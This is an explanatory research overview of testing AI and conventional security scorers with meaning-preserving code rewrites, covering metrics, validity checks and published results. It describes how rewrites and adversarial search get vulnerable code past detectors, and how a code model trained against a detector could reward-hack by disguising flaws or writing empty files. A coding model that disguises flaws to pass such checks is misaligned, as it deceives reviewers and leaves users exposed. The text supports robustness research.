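# Meaning-preserving code rewrites as a stress test for AI security scorers

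## What are meaning-preserving rewrites, and why test security scorers with them?

A security scorer is a tool or model that outputs a verdict or score on whether code is vulnerable or malicious. Software companies use scorers to decide which changes may enter a product. Researchers use them to grade AI models that write or inspect code, and some developers of such models use the score as a training reward. A meaning-preserving rewrite, usually called a semantics-preserving transformation in the research literature, changes a program's text but not its behaviour, so it cannot make dangerous code safe. If a scorer flags a program before the rewrite and clears it afterwards, one of the two verdicts is wrong, and a tester can tell this without inspecting the code again.

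### What scorers look for

The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *Software Vulnerability*, defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software code that an attacker could exploit. The classic example is the buffer overflow. A program reserves space for a hundred characters, then copies a visitor's message into it without checking the length. A longer message spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the message carefully can sometimes take control of the program. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, distinguish an individual flaw from the kind of defect it belongs to, which they call a weakness. Two public catalogues follow the same division, with Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) listing individual flaws and Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifying the kinds.

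Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or locking a computer's owner out. It does this harm when it runs as intended, whereas a vulnerability does nothing until an outsider supplies the input that triggers it. Most vulnerable code comes from people who made a mistake and have no reason to hide it, while malware authors have good reason to hide what their code does. A deliberately planted vulnerability looks like a mistake, but its author, like a malware author, wants it to pass inspection.

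### Four kinds of scorer

Static analysers are the oldest kind. They look for flaws without running the code, using rules or data-flow analysis. A simple rule might flag every call to a function known to be unsafe. Data-flow analysis traces a value through the program, for example from a web form to a database query, and raises an alert if nothing along the way has cleaned it. Hermann and colleagues reviewed 246 static analysers from the research literature. Together they cover 161 CWE types, but most concentrate on a few familiar ones, such as injection flaws and memory errors. Static analysers can also produce many false alarms.

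A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its developers collect functions labelled "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" and train a neural network to predict the label from the text of the code or from a graph of its structure. The classifier outputs only a yes or no, or a probability. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, examined six such systems, all from the leaderboard of a standard benchmark. That generation of classifiers is now outdated, but much of the method for testing scorers with rewrites was developed on it.

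An LLM detector is a large language model that reads code without running it and gives a security verdict. The developer typically writes a prompt that includes the code and asks for a label, sometimes with reasons. GitHub offers a similar product. According to GitHub's *AI powered security detections*, the engine uses specialised prompts, doesn't need a working build, and may search the rest of the repository for context before it flags anything.

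The newest kind is the detection agent, a language model with tools that searches a whole repository, runs code and tests its own guesses. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that first analyses the full repository and draws up a threat model, an account of what the software has to protect. It then checks each new change against that model. When it finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated environment before proposing a patch for a human to review. OpenAI renamed the product Codex Security in March 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a similar service, which follows variables across files and re-examines each finding to prove or disprove it.

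Static analysers, classifiers and LLM detectors judge from the code as written, whereas an agent can also produce a proof-of-concept input, which triggers the vulnerability when the program runs. If the program crashes, the crash is evidence of the vulnerability whatever the variables are called. The agent still has to read the code to decide where to try, so the way the code looks can affect whether it finds such an input.

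### Where the verdicts count

The most straightforward use of a security scorer is as a release gate. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others review before it is merged into the shared code. GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection* describes rules that block the merge if a required scanner raises an alert of a chosen severity, has not finished its analysis, or has not been configured. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) write in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* that LLM detectors already act as such gates at scale, without human review. GitHub is more cautious with its own AI detections, which entered public preview in July 2026. *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) describes the findings as informational, meaning they do not block a merge. *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path*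 reports that teams can set a severity at which a Codex Security scan fails the build, though OpenAI recommends starting with advisory results.

Scorers also check code that AI models write. Since June 2026, GitHub has automatically run CodeQL, its static analyser, on the work of third-party coding agents such as Claude and Codex. If CodeQL finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalising the pull request, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). The aim is safer code, but the process directly checks only whether the alert has gone.

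Benchmarks also need graders. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) takes its tests from CyberGym, a collection of tasks built on known vulnerabilities. In the paper's main setting, an agent receives a codebase and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. The grader runs both versions on that input and checks whether each crashes, without analyzing the code itself.

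Security scorers get the least human attention per verdict when they are used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained code models this way, with an 8-billion-parameter vulnerability detector as part of the reward. Code received 2 points if the detector judged it secure and none if the detector flagged it. They decided against static analysers because they cover a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, they run too slowly for thousands of attempts per training step, and many of them need complete programs that compile, while the tasks often ask for a single function.

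Wu and colleagues also saw that a model could earn the security reward by writing an empty file, which contains no vulnerabilities. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. To prevent it, they added rewards for staying close to the length and structure of the code the model wrote before training. A scorer could also be used to remove flagged samples from the data before training starts, and its errors would then carry over unnoticed into the data the model learns from.

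### Same behaviour, different text

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses observational equivalence as its exact definition of "does the same thing". Two versions of a codebase are observationally equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same error, have the same effects on the outside world, and either both halt or both run for ever. A rewrite preserves meaning if the code it produces is always equivalent to the code it started from. Equivalence is transitive, so applying ten such rewrites in a row also preserves meaning. Two versions can run at different speeds and still be equivalent.

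The requirement that an equivalent program match the original on "every possible input" matters for security because it covers malicious messages that nobody sends in normal use. If the original mishandles such a message, the equivalent program must mishandle it in exactly the same way. Risse and Böhme use a weaker definition, in which a rewrite only has to leave the correct label, vulnerable or not, unchanged. Determining whether a given rewrite meets either standard is a separate and difficult problem.

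The following function, in the C programming language, adds up the prices in a basket.

```c
/* Add up the prices in a basket. */
int total(const int *prices, int count) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++) {
        sum = sum + prices[i];
    }
    return sum;
}
```

So does this one.

```c
static int add(int a, int b) {
    return a + b;
}

int total(const int *v0, int v1) {
    int v2 = 0;
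    int v3 = 0;
    while (v3 < v1) {
        v2 = add(v2, v0[v3]);
        v3++;
    }
    if (0) {
        v2 = 100;
    }
    return v2;
}
```

Most rewrites in the literature fall into four classes, and the second version contains at least one change from each. The most superficial class covers names, comments and layout. Here, the comment has been removed and `prices` has become `v0`. A compiler discards most of this information, and an analyser that works on the parsed program can ignore it. But a language model receives it as part of its input, and the name `prices` is a strong hint about what the code is for.

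Another class of rewrite adds code that never runs, such as a block under `if (0)`, which C skips because it treats zero as false. A reader who knows that rule can ignore the block, but it may affect the score from a scorer that has learned to associate certain phrases with safe or unsafe code.

Control-flow changes alter how a program reaches the same result. Examples include replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop, swapping the two branches of a condition, and turning a loop into a function that calls itself. These changes can affect static analysers too, because a rule written for one arrangement of the code may not match another.

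The last class of rewrites changes how the code is divided into functions and files. Here, the addition moves to a separate function, `add`. This small example is still easy to follow, but many classifiers receive one function at a time, and a scorer given only `total` would lack the code for `add`. In a real project, the helper may be in another file.

Studies use these classes in different proportions. Risse and Böhme used 11 rewrites and Mahmud and colleagues used 14, mostly small edits within a function. Zhu and colleagues doubted that such edits resemble changes to real software, so they looked for changes that programmers already make. They selected about two thousand C and C++ commits (saved changes) from a public collection of 702,062 and used a language model to help sort them into 48 recurring patterns, 25 of which concern structure. A typical one moves repeated clean-up code into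 a shared helper function. They were interested in defense, since a company might rewrite its own code to slow down an attacker's agent while the company looks for the flaws itself. On this view, the weakness that lets bad code past a defender's scorer could also keep an attacker from finding a flaw.

### What a changed verdict means

Suppose a scorer flags a vulnerable function, then clears it after a tester renames the variables. The flaw is still there and the program behaves as before, so something other than its behaviour changed the verdict. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it when checking a single answer is difficult but the relation between two answers is known. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still catch a faulty calculator if it gives a different value for the sine of π − 1.234. This approach saves a lot of work when testing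 scorers, because labelling a function as vulnerable takes expertise, and every faithful rewrite inherits the label without having to be labelled again.

The property under test is usually called robustness, which *LLMxCPG* (2025), a paper on a vulnerability detector, describes as consistent performance when code undergoes meaning-preserving changes. A scorer can be robust without detecting flaws, for example by flagging everything. Risse and Böhme therefore also test whether the verdict changes when a programmer repairs the flaw, even if the repair is a single line. A scorer that passes both tests is at least responding to something connected with the flaw.

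Before blaming a failure on the code's appearance, testers need to rule out chance and a limited budget. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and agents vary more because they take many steps. Mahmud and colleagues, who study agents that repair software rather than scorers, run each agent repeatedly on both the original and the variants, and report the difference with a confidence interval. A single success followed by a single failure would prove very little. Budget limits matter mainly for agents. CyberGym's default budget is 2 dollars or 100 steps per task, and an agent that needs longer to work through rearranged code may run out before it reaches the flaw. The rewrite still caused that failure, but unlike a misreading, it might go away with a larger budget.

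### Counting the losses

On unmodified code, recall is the share of vulnerable or malicious samples that a scorer flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless samples that it flags. Two other measures describe how rewriting changes its verdicts. The attack success rate is the share of correctly flagged samples whose verdict flips to harmless after a rewrite. Complete resistance, introduced by Sun and colleagues, is the share of correctly flagged samples that stay flagged under every rewrite tested. Both measures exclude samples that the scorer missed before any rewrite, since it had already judged them harmless.

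In an invented example, a scorer flags 700 of 1,000 vulnerable functions and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones. A tester then applies two rewrites separately to each of the 700. The scorer misses 300 of them after renaming and 250 after dead code is added. Fifty functions are in both groups, so the scorer misses 500 after at least one rewrite and still flags the other 200 after each.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
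|---|---|---|
| Recall | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| False positive rate | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Attack success rate, renaming | 300 / 700 | 43% |
| Attack success rate, dead code | 250 / 700 | 36% |
| Attack success rate, either rewrite | 500 / 700 | 71% |
| Complete resistance | 200 / 700 | 29% |
| Worst-case recall | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

Each rewrite alone defeats fewer than half of the correct verdicts, but an attacker who can try both defeats 71% of them. An average over rewrites can therefore make a scorer look more robust than it is. Worst-case recall, in the last row, is the share of all vulnerable functions that the scorer still catches when the attacker picks the more effective rewrite for each one. It equals recall multiplied by complete resistance. Sun and colleagues report the same loss as a drop in recall, which here is 50 percentage points.

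"Worst case" means the worst among the rewrites tested. Adding a third rewrite could lower complete resistance below 29% but could never raise it, so figures from studies that use different sets of rewrites are not directly comparable. A high figure also means little without the false positive rate, because a scorer that flags everything has perfect recall and perfect complete resistance but a 100% false positive rate. Even a 5% rate is a burden in practice. In a codebase of 1,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, the hypothetical scorer would raise about seven true alarms and fifty false ones. These false alarms limit how far its owner can increase resistance by making it flag more code.

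### How hard the test pushes

The same scorer can look solid or fragile depending on how the tester chooses the rewrites. The mildest test picks them at random. For each variant, Mahmud and colleagues' generator draws three of its 14 rewrites and applies them at 70% of the eligible places in the files it selects, without knowing how the agent under test responds. They chose this design to get a lower bound on the damage, because someone who looks for the agent's weak points can only do more. Random rewriting is also the right model for innocent changes, such as a programmer tidying up a file.

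A stronger test searches for rewrites that fool the scorer. The tester, or an attacker, tries a rewrite, observes the scorer's response and keeps any change that moves the verdict towards "harmless". How well this works depends on how much access they have to the scorer. If they have its internal weights, they can calculate which changes help. If they can only submit code and see the verdict, they have to use trial and error. Without even that access, they may search against a different scorer and hope that the results carry over. Rewrites that were found against one scorer and also fool another are said to transfer. The more often rewrites transfer, the less protection a company gains by keeping its scorer private.

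A scorer faces the strongest pressure when a code model trains against it. A search for rewrites that fool the scorer has to start again for each new program, or at least for each new scorer, and it doesn't change whoever wrote the code. Training changes the model's weights, so habits that earned reward on the training tasks can appear in code for new tasks, even if nobody intends it. The model can also do more than rewrite, since it composes the program from the start. In a setup like that of Wu and colleagues, a model that learns to remove a flaw earns 2 points. If the detector responds to appearance, a model that learns to write the same flaw in a form the detector passes also earns 2 points, so the security reward alone doesn't favor removing the flaw over disguising it.

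## How can one be sure that a rewrite changed nothing but appearance?

Every robustness measure defined so far assumes that the rewrite preserved the program's behaviour. If the rewrite accidentally removed the flaw, a scorer that clears the new version is right, but the result counts as a successful attack. No procedure can determine whether two programs are equivalent in every case, so testers rely on partial checks.

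### Published rewrites that changed behaviour

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, tried to reuse rewrites that other researchers had published. They found 94 in 28 papers. Nineteen of the papers came with code, and four of those had several rewrites for C or C++, which left 39 to test. They ran each one on functions from Devign, a collection of 27,318 C and C++ functions labelled vulnerable or not, and read up to 20 of the results by hand. Twenty-three of the 39 changed what a function did. None of the 16 that passed this check came from NatGen, a 2022 project that used its rewrites to train a code model.

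A rewriting rule failed if even one of its outputs was wrong, so a rule that nearly always works counts the same as one that never does. The result therefore does not mean that 23 in 39 rewritten functions were broken. The check could also miss bad rules. A rule that breaks one function in twenty has about a 36% chance of passing twenty inspections.

Many of the failures came from applying rules to code their makers had not planned for. Some Devign functions contain assembly code, which one of the renaming tools did not handle. Another rule moved the declaration of a loop counter into the loop, which leaves the counter undeclared in any later loop that uses it. Other rules needed a whole file, but Devign supplies single functions. These problems may therefore have affected the original experiments less than the reuse, but anyone who borrows a rule has to check it again on their own code.

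### From parsing to fuzzing

The weakest check is whether the new version still parses, meaning that it follows the language's grammar. Many vulnerability datasets consist of single functions cut out of larger projects, with types and macros missing, so even the original code can produce parser errors. Sun and colleagues therefore passed a rewrite if the parser found no more errors in it than in the original. About 99.5% passed. But a parser accepts any well-formed program, including one that behaves differently from the original.

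A compiler also checks that every name is declared and that the types fit together, so it would usually catch the lost loop counter. But if the file has a global variable with the same name, the code compiles and the second loop overwrites the global. Sun and colleagues compiled rewritten versions of 1,434 functions that could stand alone. Every version with an added comment, preprocessor block or dead branch compiled, but only 90.9% of the renamed ones did, because 131 renamings collided with names from the standard headers. Sun and colleagues do not claim that the rewritten programs behave the same when run, since their dataset lacks what is needed to run them. This hardly matters for comments, which the compiler discards, but it matters a great deal for changes to live code, because a loop that stops one element too early still compiles.

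Running the project's own tests is the first real check on behaviour. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,062 tests from 40 JavaScript applications on the output of two earlier rewriting tools. The original programs passed all of them. After JS-Obfuscator, a conventional tool for making code hard to read, 88.46% passed. After their adaptation of the Familiar Pattern Attack, which uses a language model to insert branches that mislead other models, 68.52% passed. When they let a language model rewrite the programs freely, 79.13% passed.

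Tian and colleagues had built a competing tool, which passed every test, but they traced several of these tools' failures to specific faults. In one application, the obfuscator moved an assignment out of a condition that had kept it from running. The assignment then raised an error that blocked 264 tests, nearly a quarter of all the tests the obfuscator failed. A pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how many separate mistakes a tool made. The Familiar Pattern Attack increased the size of the code by only 0.28%, yet it broke almost a third of the tests. It checked each inserted pattern on its own, without running the surrounding program, so it missed variables that were undefined at the point of insertion.

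Tests also miss a good deal. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six language models, including GPT-4o and others now well behind the frontier, to speed up or simplify short Python programs. They told the models to return the original program if they could not change it safely. They then ran both versions on the same inputs and compared the outputs, a method called differential testing. A fuzzer, which generates inputs automatically, supplied 1,000 or 2,000 inputs per program, and one mismatch was enough to fail the rewrite. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of rewrites failed.

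Of the 933 faulty rewrites, 202 had passed all the tests that came with the program. More tests did not help, since a slightly larger share passed in the dataset with about 21 tests per problem than in the one with about eight. If every sound rewrite also passed its tests, about 7% of the rewrites that passed were faulty.

Differential testing depends on which inputs the tester tries. The fuzzer in this study produced only inputs that met the program's expected constraints, such as the right types. That is reasonable for judging ordinary refactoring, but attackers often use inputs the programmer did not expect. Differential testing can also be much stricter than a test suite. Tian and colleagues tried 500 inputs per application, based on its tests and public functions, and report that the obfuscated code gave different results from the original on 91.70% of them, against 83.74% for the Familiar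 Pattern Attack, even though the obfuscator had done better on the tests. A test usually checks a few chosen properties of a result, so a tool that alters some other detail on almost every call can pass most tests and still fail the comparison.

Zhu and colleagues, who rewrote C and C++ projects in the style of real commits, used the fullest set of checks. They rebuilt each project and ran its tests. They also ran a fuzzer on the original for 48 hours, saved the inputs and outputs, and replayed the inputs on the rewritten version. They describe even these checks as unsound, meaning that a rewrite can pass them without being equivalent. One reason is that the fuzzer ran on the original, so nothing steered it towards branches that exist only in the rewritten code. Another is that the coding agent saw the errors from each failed check and tried again, so it may have produced code that passes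 the checks but is wrong elsewhere.

Zhu and colleagues also read 63 of the rewrites, from three projects, line by line. They judged 58 equivalent to the original code. The other five, about 8%, changed how the program handles a null pointer, which is a pointer that doesn't point to anything. In the compression library c-blosc2, for example, passing a null pointer as the name of a compression method crashed the program before the rewrite, but afterward the library used a default method and kept running.

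### Keeping the function and keeping the flaw

Zhu and colleagues still counted the null-pointer changes as preserving function, because the inputs that trigger their target vulnerabilities are never empty. That is defensible for their experiment, but the changes remove a crash, so the two versions are not strictly equivalent. A scorer asked whether that piece of code could crash on a null pointer should give a different answer after the rewrite.

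A rewrite can keep everything that users rely on and still remove a flaw. Ordinary tests are poor at detecting this because programmers write them to check what the program should do, not whether a flaw such as an overflow is still present. A rewrite can also break an unrelated feature and leave the vulnerability intact. The label "vulnerable" is then still correct, so the sample can still test a scorer, although a real attacker would struggle to get such a visibly broken change accepted.

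A tester can check directly whether the flaw survives by replaying a proof-of-concept input on the new version. Tian and colleagues had one such input for each of their 40 applications. Of these, 37 still worked after the obfuscator ran, and 33 after the Familiar Pattern Attack. A failed replay does not prove that the flaw is gone, because the program may have broken before reaching it. In C, a rewrite can also shift the memory layout so that an overflow lands somewhere harmless on that run. In either case, the tester no longer has evidence that the code is still vulnerable.

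A successful replay shows only that one route to the flaw remains open, so the flaw may still be harder to reach than before. This is a concern with the rewrites of Zhu and colleagues, because some of their patterns add checks before memory operations or replace fixed buffers with containers that manage their own size, and programmers make the same changes to fix vulnerabilities. Of the three patterns that hurt the agents most, two change how the code manages memory. If such a rewrite closed most routes but left the recorded one open, the agent would face a harder problem, not just unfamiliar-looking code.

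Replay also requires a working input, which most function-level datasets do not provide. For harmless samples, the check is instead that the rewrite has not introduced a flaw. Rewritten malware requires evidence that it still causes the same harm.

### Making rewrites safe across a repository

Testers can also try to prevent bad rewrites instead of catching them afterwards, for example by using only the simplest kinds. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) used only variable renaming and dead code insertion because these could be "safely applied without any semantic analysis". That is roughly true of a short, standalone function, but Mahmud and colleagues found that it fails in whole Python repositories, where a program can inspect its own code. For example, the function below returns all of its local variables.

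```python
def settings():
    host = "localhost"
    port = 8080
    return locals()
```

Some programs inspect their own code, which is called reflection. If a program looks up its variables by name, renaming one such as `port` can change the result, and so can adding an unused variable. Some popular Python frameworks depend on reflection. If a framework examines every method in a class, adding a method that is never called can also change the program's behaviour.

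Missing type information causes a different problem. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is safe for numbers but not for text, where it turns "sunflower" into "flowersun", and Python code often doesn't declare which type a variable holds. Names are unreliable too. One rewrite replaces a `for` loop with calls to Python's built-in functions `iter` and `next`, but a project may define its own function called `next`. Each of these cases is rare, but a single variant of a repository changes thousands of places, so a rule that rarely fails will probably fail somewhere.

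Mahmud and colleagues therefore require equivalence to hold for any eligible places in any source file of any repository, so one counterexample disqualifies a transformation. To meet this standard, they set conditions for each of their 14 transformations and skip any place where the conditions cannot be confirmed from the code. The operand swap, for instance, goes ahead only if an analysis tool can infer that both sides have suitable types.

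They built VDL (Variant Distribution Language), a small programming language that uses these transformations to describe random families of variants. A VDL program can choose at random which transformations to use, in which files and at how many places. Only one VDL instruction alters code, and it can apply only transformations from the catalogue. Since equivalence carries over from each step to the next, every variant is equivalent to the original, whatever the random choices. Each variant also keeps the original test files, so success means the same thing before and after the rewrite.

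This proof assumes that the 14 transformations are safe, which Mahmud and colleagues support with experiments. They applied each one by itself at every eligible place in three large Python projects with about 43,000 tests between them, and no test changed its outcome. This did not cover code that another transformation had already altered. They also ran the relevant tests on every finished variant before giving it to an agent, which partly fills that gap. They call the result "evidence rather than proof".

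### Separating the rewrite from the agent's luck

A tester learns little from even a valid rewrite unless repeated runs rule out chance. Mahmud and colleagues gave their bug-repairing agents 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted every task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants.

One run per variant may seem too few, but it makes the best use of a fixed budget. Suppose a tester can afford *R* runs and spends *K* of them on each variant. Let *σ²* be the variance in the agent's chance of success from one variant to another, and *ν* the average variance that comes from the agent's own randomness. The variance of the estimated success rate is then

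(*K* × *σ²* + *ν*) / *R*

which is smallest when *K* is 1. Repeating runs on the same variant reduces only the agent's randomness, while a fresh variant averages out both sources at once. The price is that the tester cannot tell whether a particular variant is unusually hard or the agent was unlucky on it.

The study tested Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each in two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and on two benchmarks, making 16 configurations. Success rates fell in 13 of them, by up to 6.7 percentage points, and in six the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16, so the effect is real but small. The intervals account for chance variation on these 54 tasks but not for the choice of tasks, and three tasks account for about two-thirds of the largest drop.

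No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen was the most robust of the four models in the simpler scaffold, mini-SWE agent, where it lost 0.2 points, but the least robust in the other scaffold, OpenCode, where it lost 5.2. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest drop of the study with mini-SWE agent but the smallest of the four models with OpenCode. A model's robustness figure therefore may not hold when someone uses the model in a different product.

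Decoys caused some of the damage. Two of the transformations add unused strings or methods whose names match words in the bug report, and Opus was misled in one project when its search returned several of them. Other agents noticed the odd code. MiniMax, for instance, found the changes in the project's history and undid them all. This happened so often in early trials that Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys, because an agent that restores the original code is no longer being tested on the transformed version.

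### What invalid rewrites do to an attack success rate

Suppose a tester reports an attack success rate *a*, and a share *e* of the rewrites turn out to be invalid. The success rate among the valid rewrites is between (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), if the scorer cleared all the invalid ones, and *a* / (1 − *e*), if it cleared none of them. In the invented example from the previous section, renaming flipped 300 of 700 correct verdicts, or 43%. If 70 of the 700 renamed functions were invalid, the true rate would be between 37% and 48%, which is still a serious weakness. But if the reported rate had been 5%, the same 70 invalid functions could account for all of it.

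Rewrites that accidentally remove the flaw are more likely to inflate the measured failure rate than to lower it, because a competent scorer tends to mark the repaired code as safe, and the test counts that as a failure. If the scorer were perfect, every recorded failure would come from an invalid rewrite. Searching for rewrites that fool the scorer makes the problem worse, because the search keeps any rewrite that changes the verdict, including those that remove the flaw. Errors also accumulate in measures that combine several rewrites. If each of five rewrites independently removes the flaw in 2% of samples, about 10% of samples will have at least one invalid version. When a scorer correctly marks such a version as safe, the sample no longer counts toward its complete resistance.

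Sun and colleagues count renamed functions that fail to compile as unsuccessful attacks, so these functions cannot inflate their success rate for renaming. The rate could still include functions that compile but behave differently after renaming.

Tian and colleagues' results show how much the correction can matter. The agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, found 25 of the 40 vulnerabilities in the original programs and 23 after the Familiar Pattern Attack. Seven of the 40 proof-of-concept inputs no longer worked after the attack, so it may not have hidden any working vulnerability from Codex. After the obfuscator was applied, Codex found 20 vulnerabilities and only three inputs no longer worked, so at least two of the five lost vulnerabilities were still in the programs.

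## How much do vulnerability detectors lose under rewrites not aimed at them?

Published losses range from 0.1% to about 80%. In all of these studies, the researchers chose their rewrites in advance or at random and never adjusted them to the detector's verdicts. The range is wide partly because the detectors and rewrites differ, and partly because the studies measure losses differently.

### Early neural detectors

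Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, tested four deep-learning detectors with Tigress, an automatic tool that transforms C programs. All four were small neural networks, which language models have since replaced, so the numbers are out of date, but the pattern of errors is still informative. SySeVR judged slices, which are short groups of related statements, while the other three judged whole functions. The team applied eight Tigress transformations to each test program. Experts then spent about 105 hours examining rewritten versions of 200 vulnerable programs and confirmed that the flaws were still there.

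On the original programs, the slice-based detector missed 9.9% of the vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the harmless ones. After rewriting, it missed 66.4% to 78.6% of the vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 15.5% to 24.0% of the harmless ones, depending on the transformation. The paper's headline miss rate of 68.1% is lower than the average for rewritten code because it also counts the original programs. Under five of the eight transformations, the detector flagged a slightly smaller share of the vulnerable samples than of the harmless ones, so a flag was no evidence that a sample was vulnerable.

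The detectors that read whole functions missed fewer flaws, between 34.5% and 70.4%, but raised false alarms on up to 59.2% of the harmless functions. For these detectors, rewriting both hid flaws and made harmless code look vulnerable.

Tigress makes many changes at once, so it is hard to tell which ones lower the detectors' performance. In one example from Li and colleagues, a transformation meant to split a function in two also turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, arrays into pointers and named constants into plain numbers. The detectors were trained on human-written code, little of which is likely to have looked like this.

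Risse and Böhme used much smaller edits, so it is easier to tell from their results which change lowers accuracy. They fine-tuned six small pre-trained language models to detect vulnerabilities, then applied ten kinds of edit separately, plus an eleventh setting that picked one of the ten at random for each function. On the Devign dataset, average accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points from 65.7%. About 54% of the functions in Devign are harmless, so a program that labelled every function harmless would score about 54%. The edits removed about a fifth of the detectors' lead over such a program.

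The average also combines edits with very different effects. Adding whitespace lowered scores by less than one point, and renaming and comment deletion each lowered them by about one. Reordering a function's parameters lowered scores by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model. Inserting a comment that contained code from the training set lowered them by 2.1 to 11.5 points, and adding an extra function and a call to it lowered them by 1.8 to 18.1. The most damaging edit for one model was often harmless to another.

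Risse and Böhme also retrained the detectors on rewritten code, which helped mainly against the same kind of rewrite. In another test, they used 13,100 vulnerable functions and the patched version of each. A detector that misses the repair gives both versions the same label and scores exactly 50%. The six detectors averaged 43.4%. A score below 50% means that a detector labeled both versions wrongly in more pairs than it labeled both correctly. Three of the six scored close to 50%. The others scored well below it, down to 29.4% for CodeBERT, so the repairs did affect their labels, but more often in the wrong direction. One possible reason is that repairs often add code, such as an extra check, and these detectors had learned to associate something about the added code with vulnerable functions.

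Bad labels do not explain such low scores. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable, they found a real flaw in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide on the other nine. With labels of that quality, a perfect detector would still score between 84% and 89% on the pairs.

### Swapping branches

*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) is by a different team from the one that used Tigress. It tested fine-tuned detectors on 23,144 C and C++ functions, about 3% of them vulnerable, and on 48,182 rewritten versions, each with one edit in one place. The most harmful of the four edits, negating a condition and swapping its two branches, reduced performance by 15.8% on average. For example, "if the message is too long, reject it; otherwise copy it" would become "if the message is not too long, copy it; otherwise reject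 it". Splitting a compound condition into separate steps reduced performance by only 1.3%. Reversing comparisons and switching between kinds of loop had effects between these two.

The study's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless functions that the detector clears. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, and the small models in the study started at about 74%. A loss of 15.8% would remove about two-thirds of such a model's advantage over random guessing if the figure is in percentage points, or about half if it is relative to the starting score.

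Some of the loss may come from the make-up of the test set. The rewrite produces one version of a function for each branch it contains, so functions without branches drop out and long, complicated ones count for more than before. This is probably not the main cause, because one model, UniXcoder, was tested on the same functions and lost only 0.1% on average across the four edits. Li and colleagues credit its pre-training, which included contrastive learning, a method that teaches a model to represent related versions of an input similarly.

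But in Risse and Böhme's experiments on Devign, UniXcoder had the largest average loss of the six models, at 4.3 points. Both results came from the same pre-trained model, fine-tuned on different data and tested with different edits. So robustness to one set of edits is not a general property of the pre-trained model, and a buyer could not rely on UniXcoder's 0.1% for a detector that someone else built on it.

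### Obfuscated code and large language models

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 larger models, without fine-tuning, on 565 vulnerable files written in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. The strongest models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. The team asked GPT-4o to rewrite each file with twelve kinds of obfuscation, which makes code harder to understand. A detection counted only if the model named the right type of vulnerability.

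Li and colleagues report how often a rewrite made a model miss a vulnerability it had previously found, as a share of all attempts. This share was highest for Solidity (10.7%) and lowest for Python (7.5%). But the models also found far more vulnerabilities in the short Solidity programs than in the other code. Dividing the losses by the average detection rate before rewriting approximates an attack success rate and reverses the order.

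| Language | Found before rewriting | Lost, share of all attempts | Lost, share of those found | Gained, share of those missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | about 18% | about 19% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | about 48% | about 8% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | about 44% | about 8% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | about 58% | about 8% |

In C, then, the models lost more than half of their few correct detections after a typical rewrite. The total number of detections hardly changed, because the models also detected vulnerabilities they had missed before the rewrite. Only a small share of misses turned into detections, but there were so many misses that the gains nearly made up for the losses. A tester who compared only the overall detection rates would see a drop of one to three percentage points and might conclude that the models were robust.

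The most damaging technique was virtualisation, which replaces a program with coded instructions and a small interpreter that runs them. On C and C++ it defeated about 80% of detections. Mixing in a second programming language defeated about 75%. Changes to names and layout generally defeated fewer, and some improved detection. For instance, stripping the formatting from Python files raised DeepSeek-V3's detection rate from 24% to 31%.

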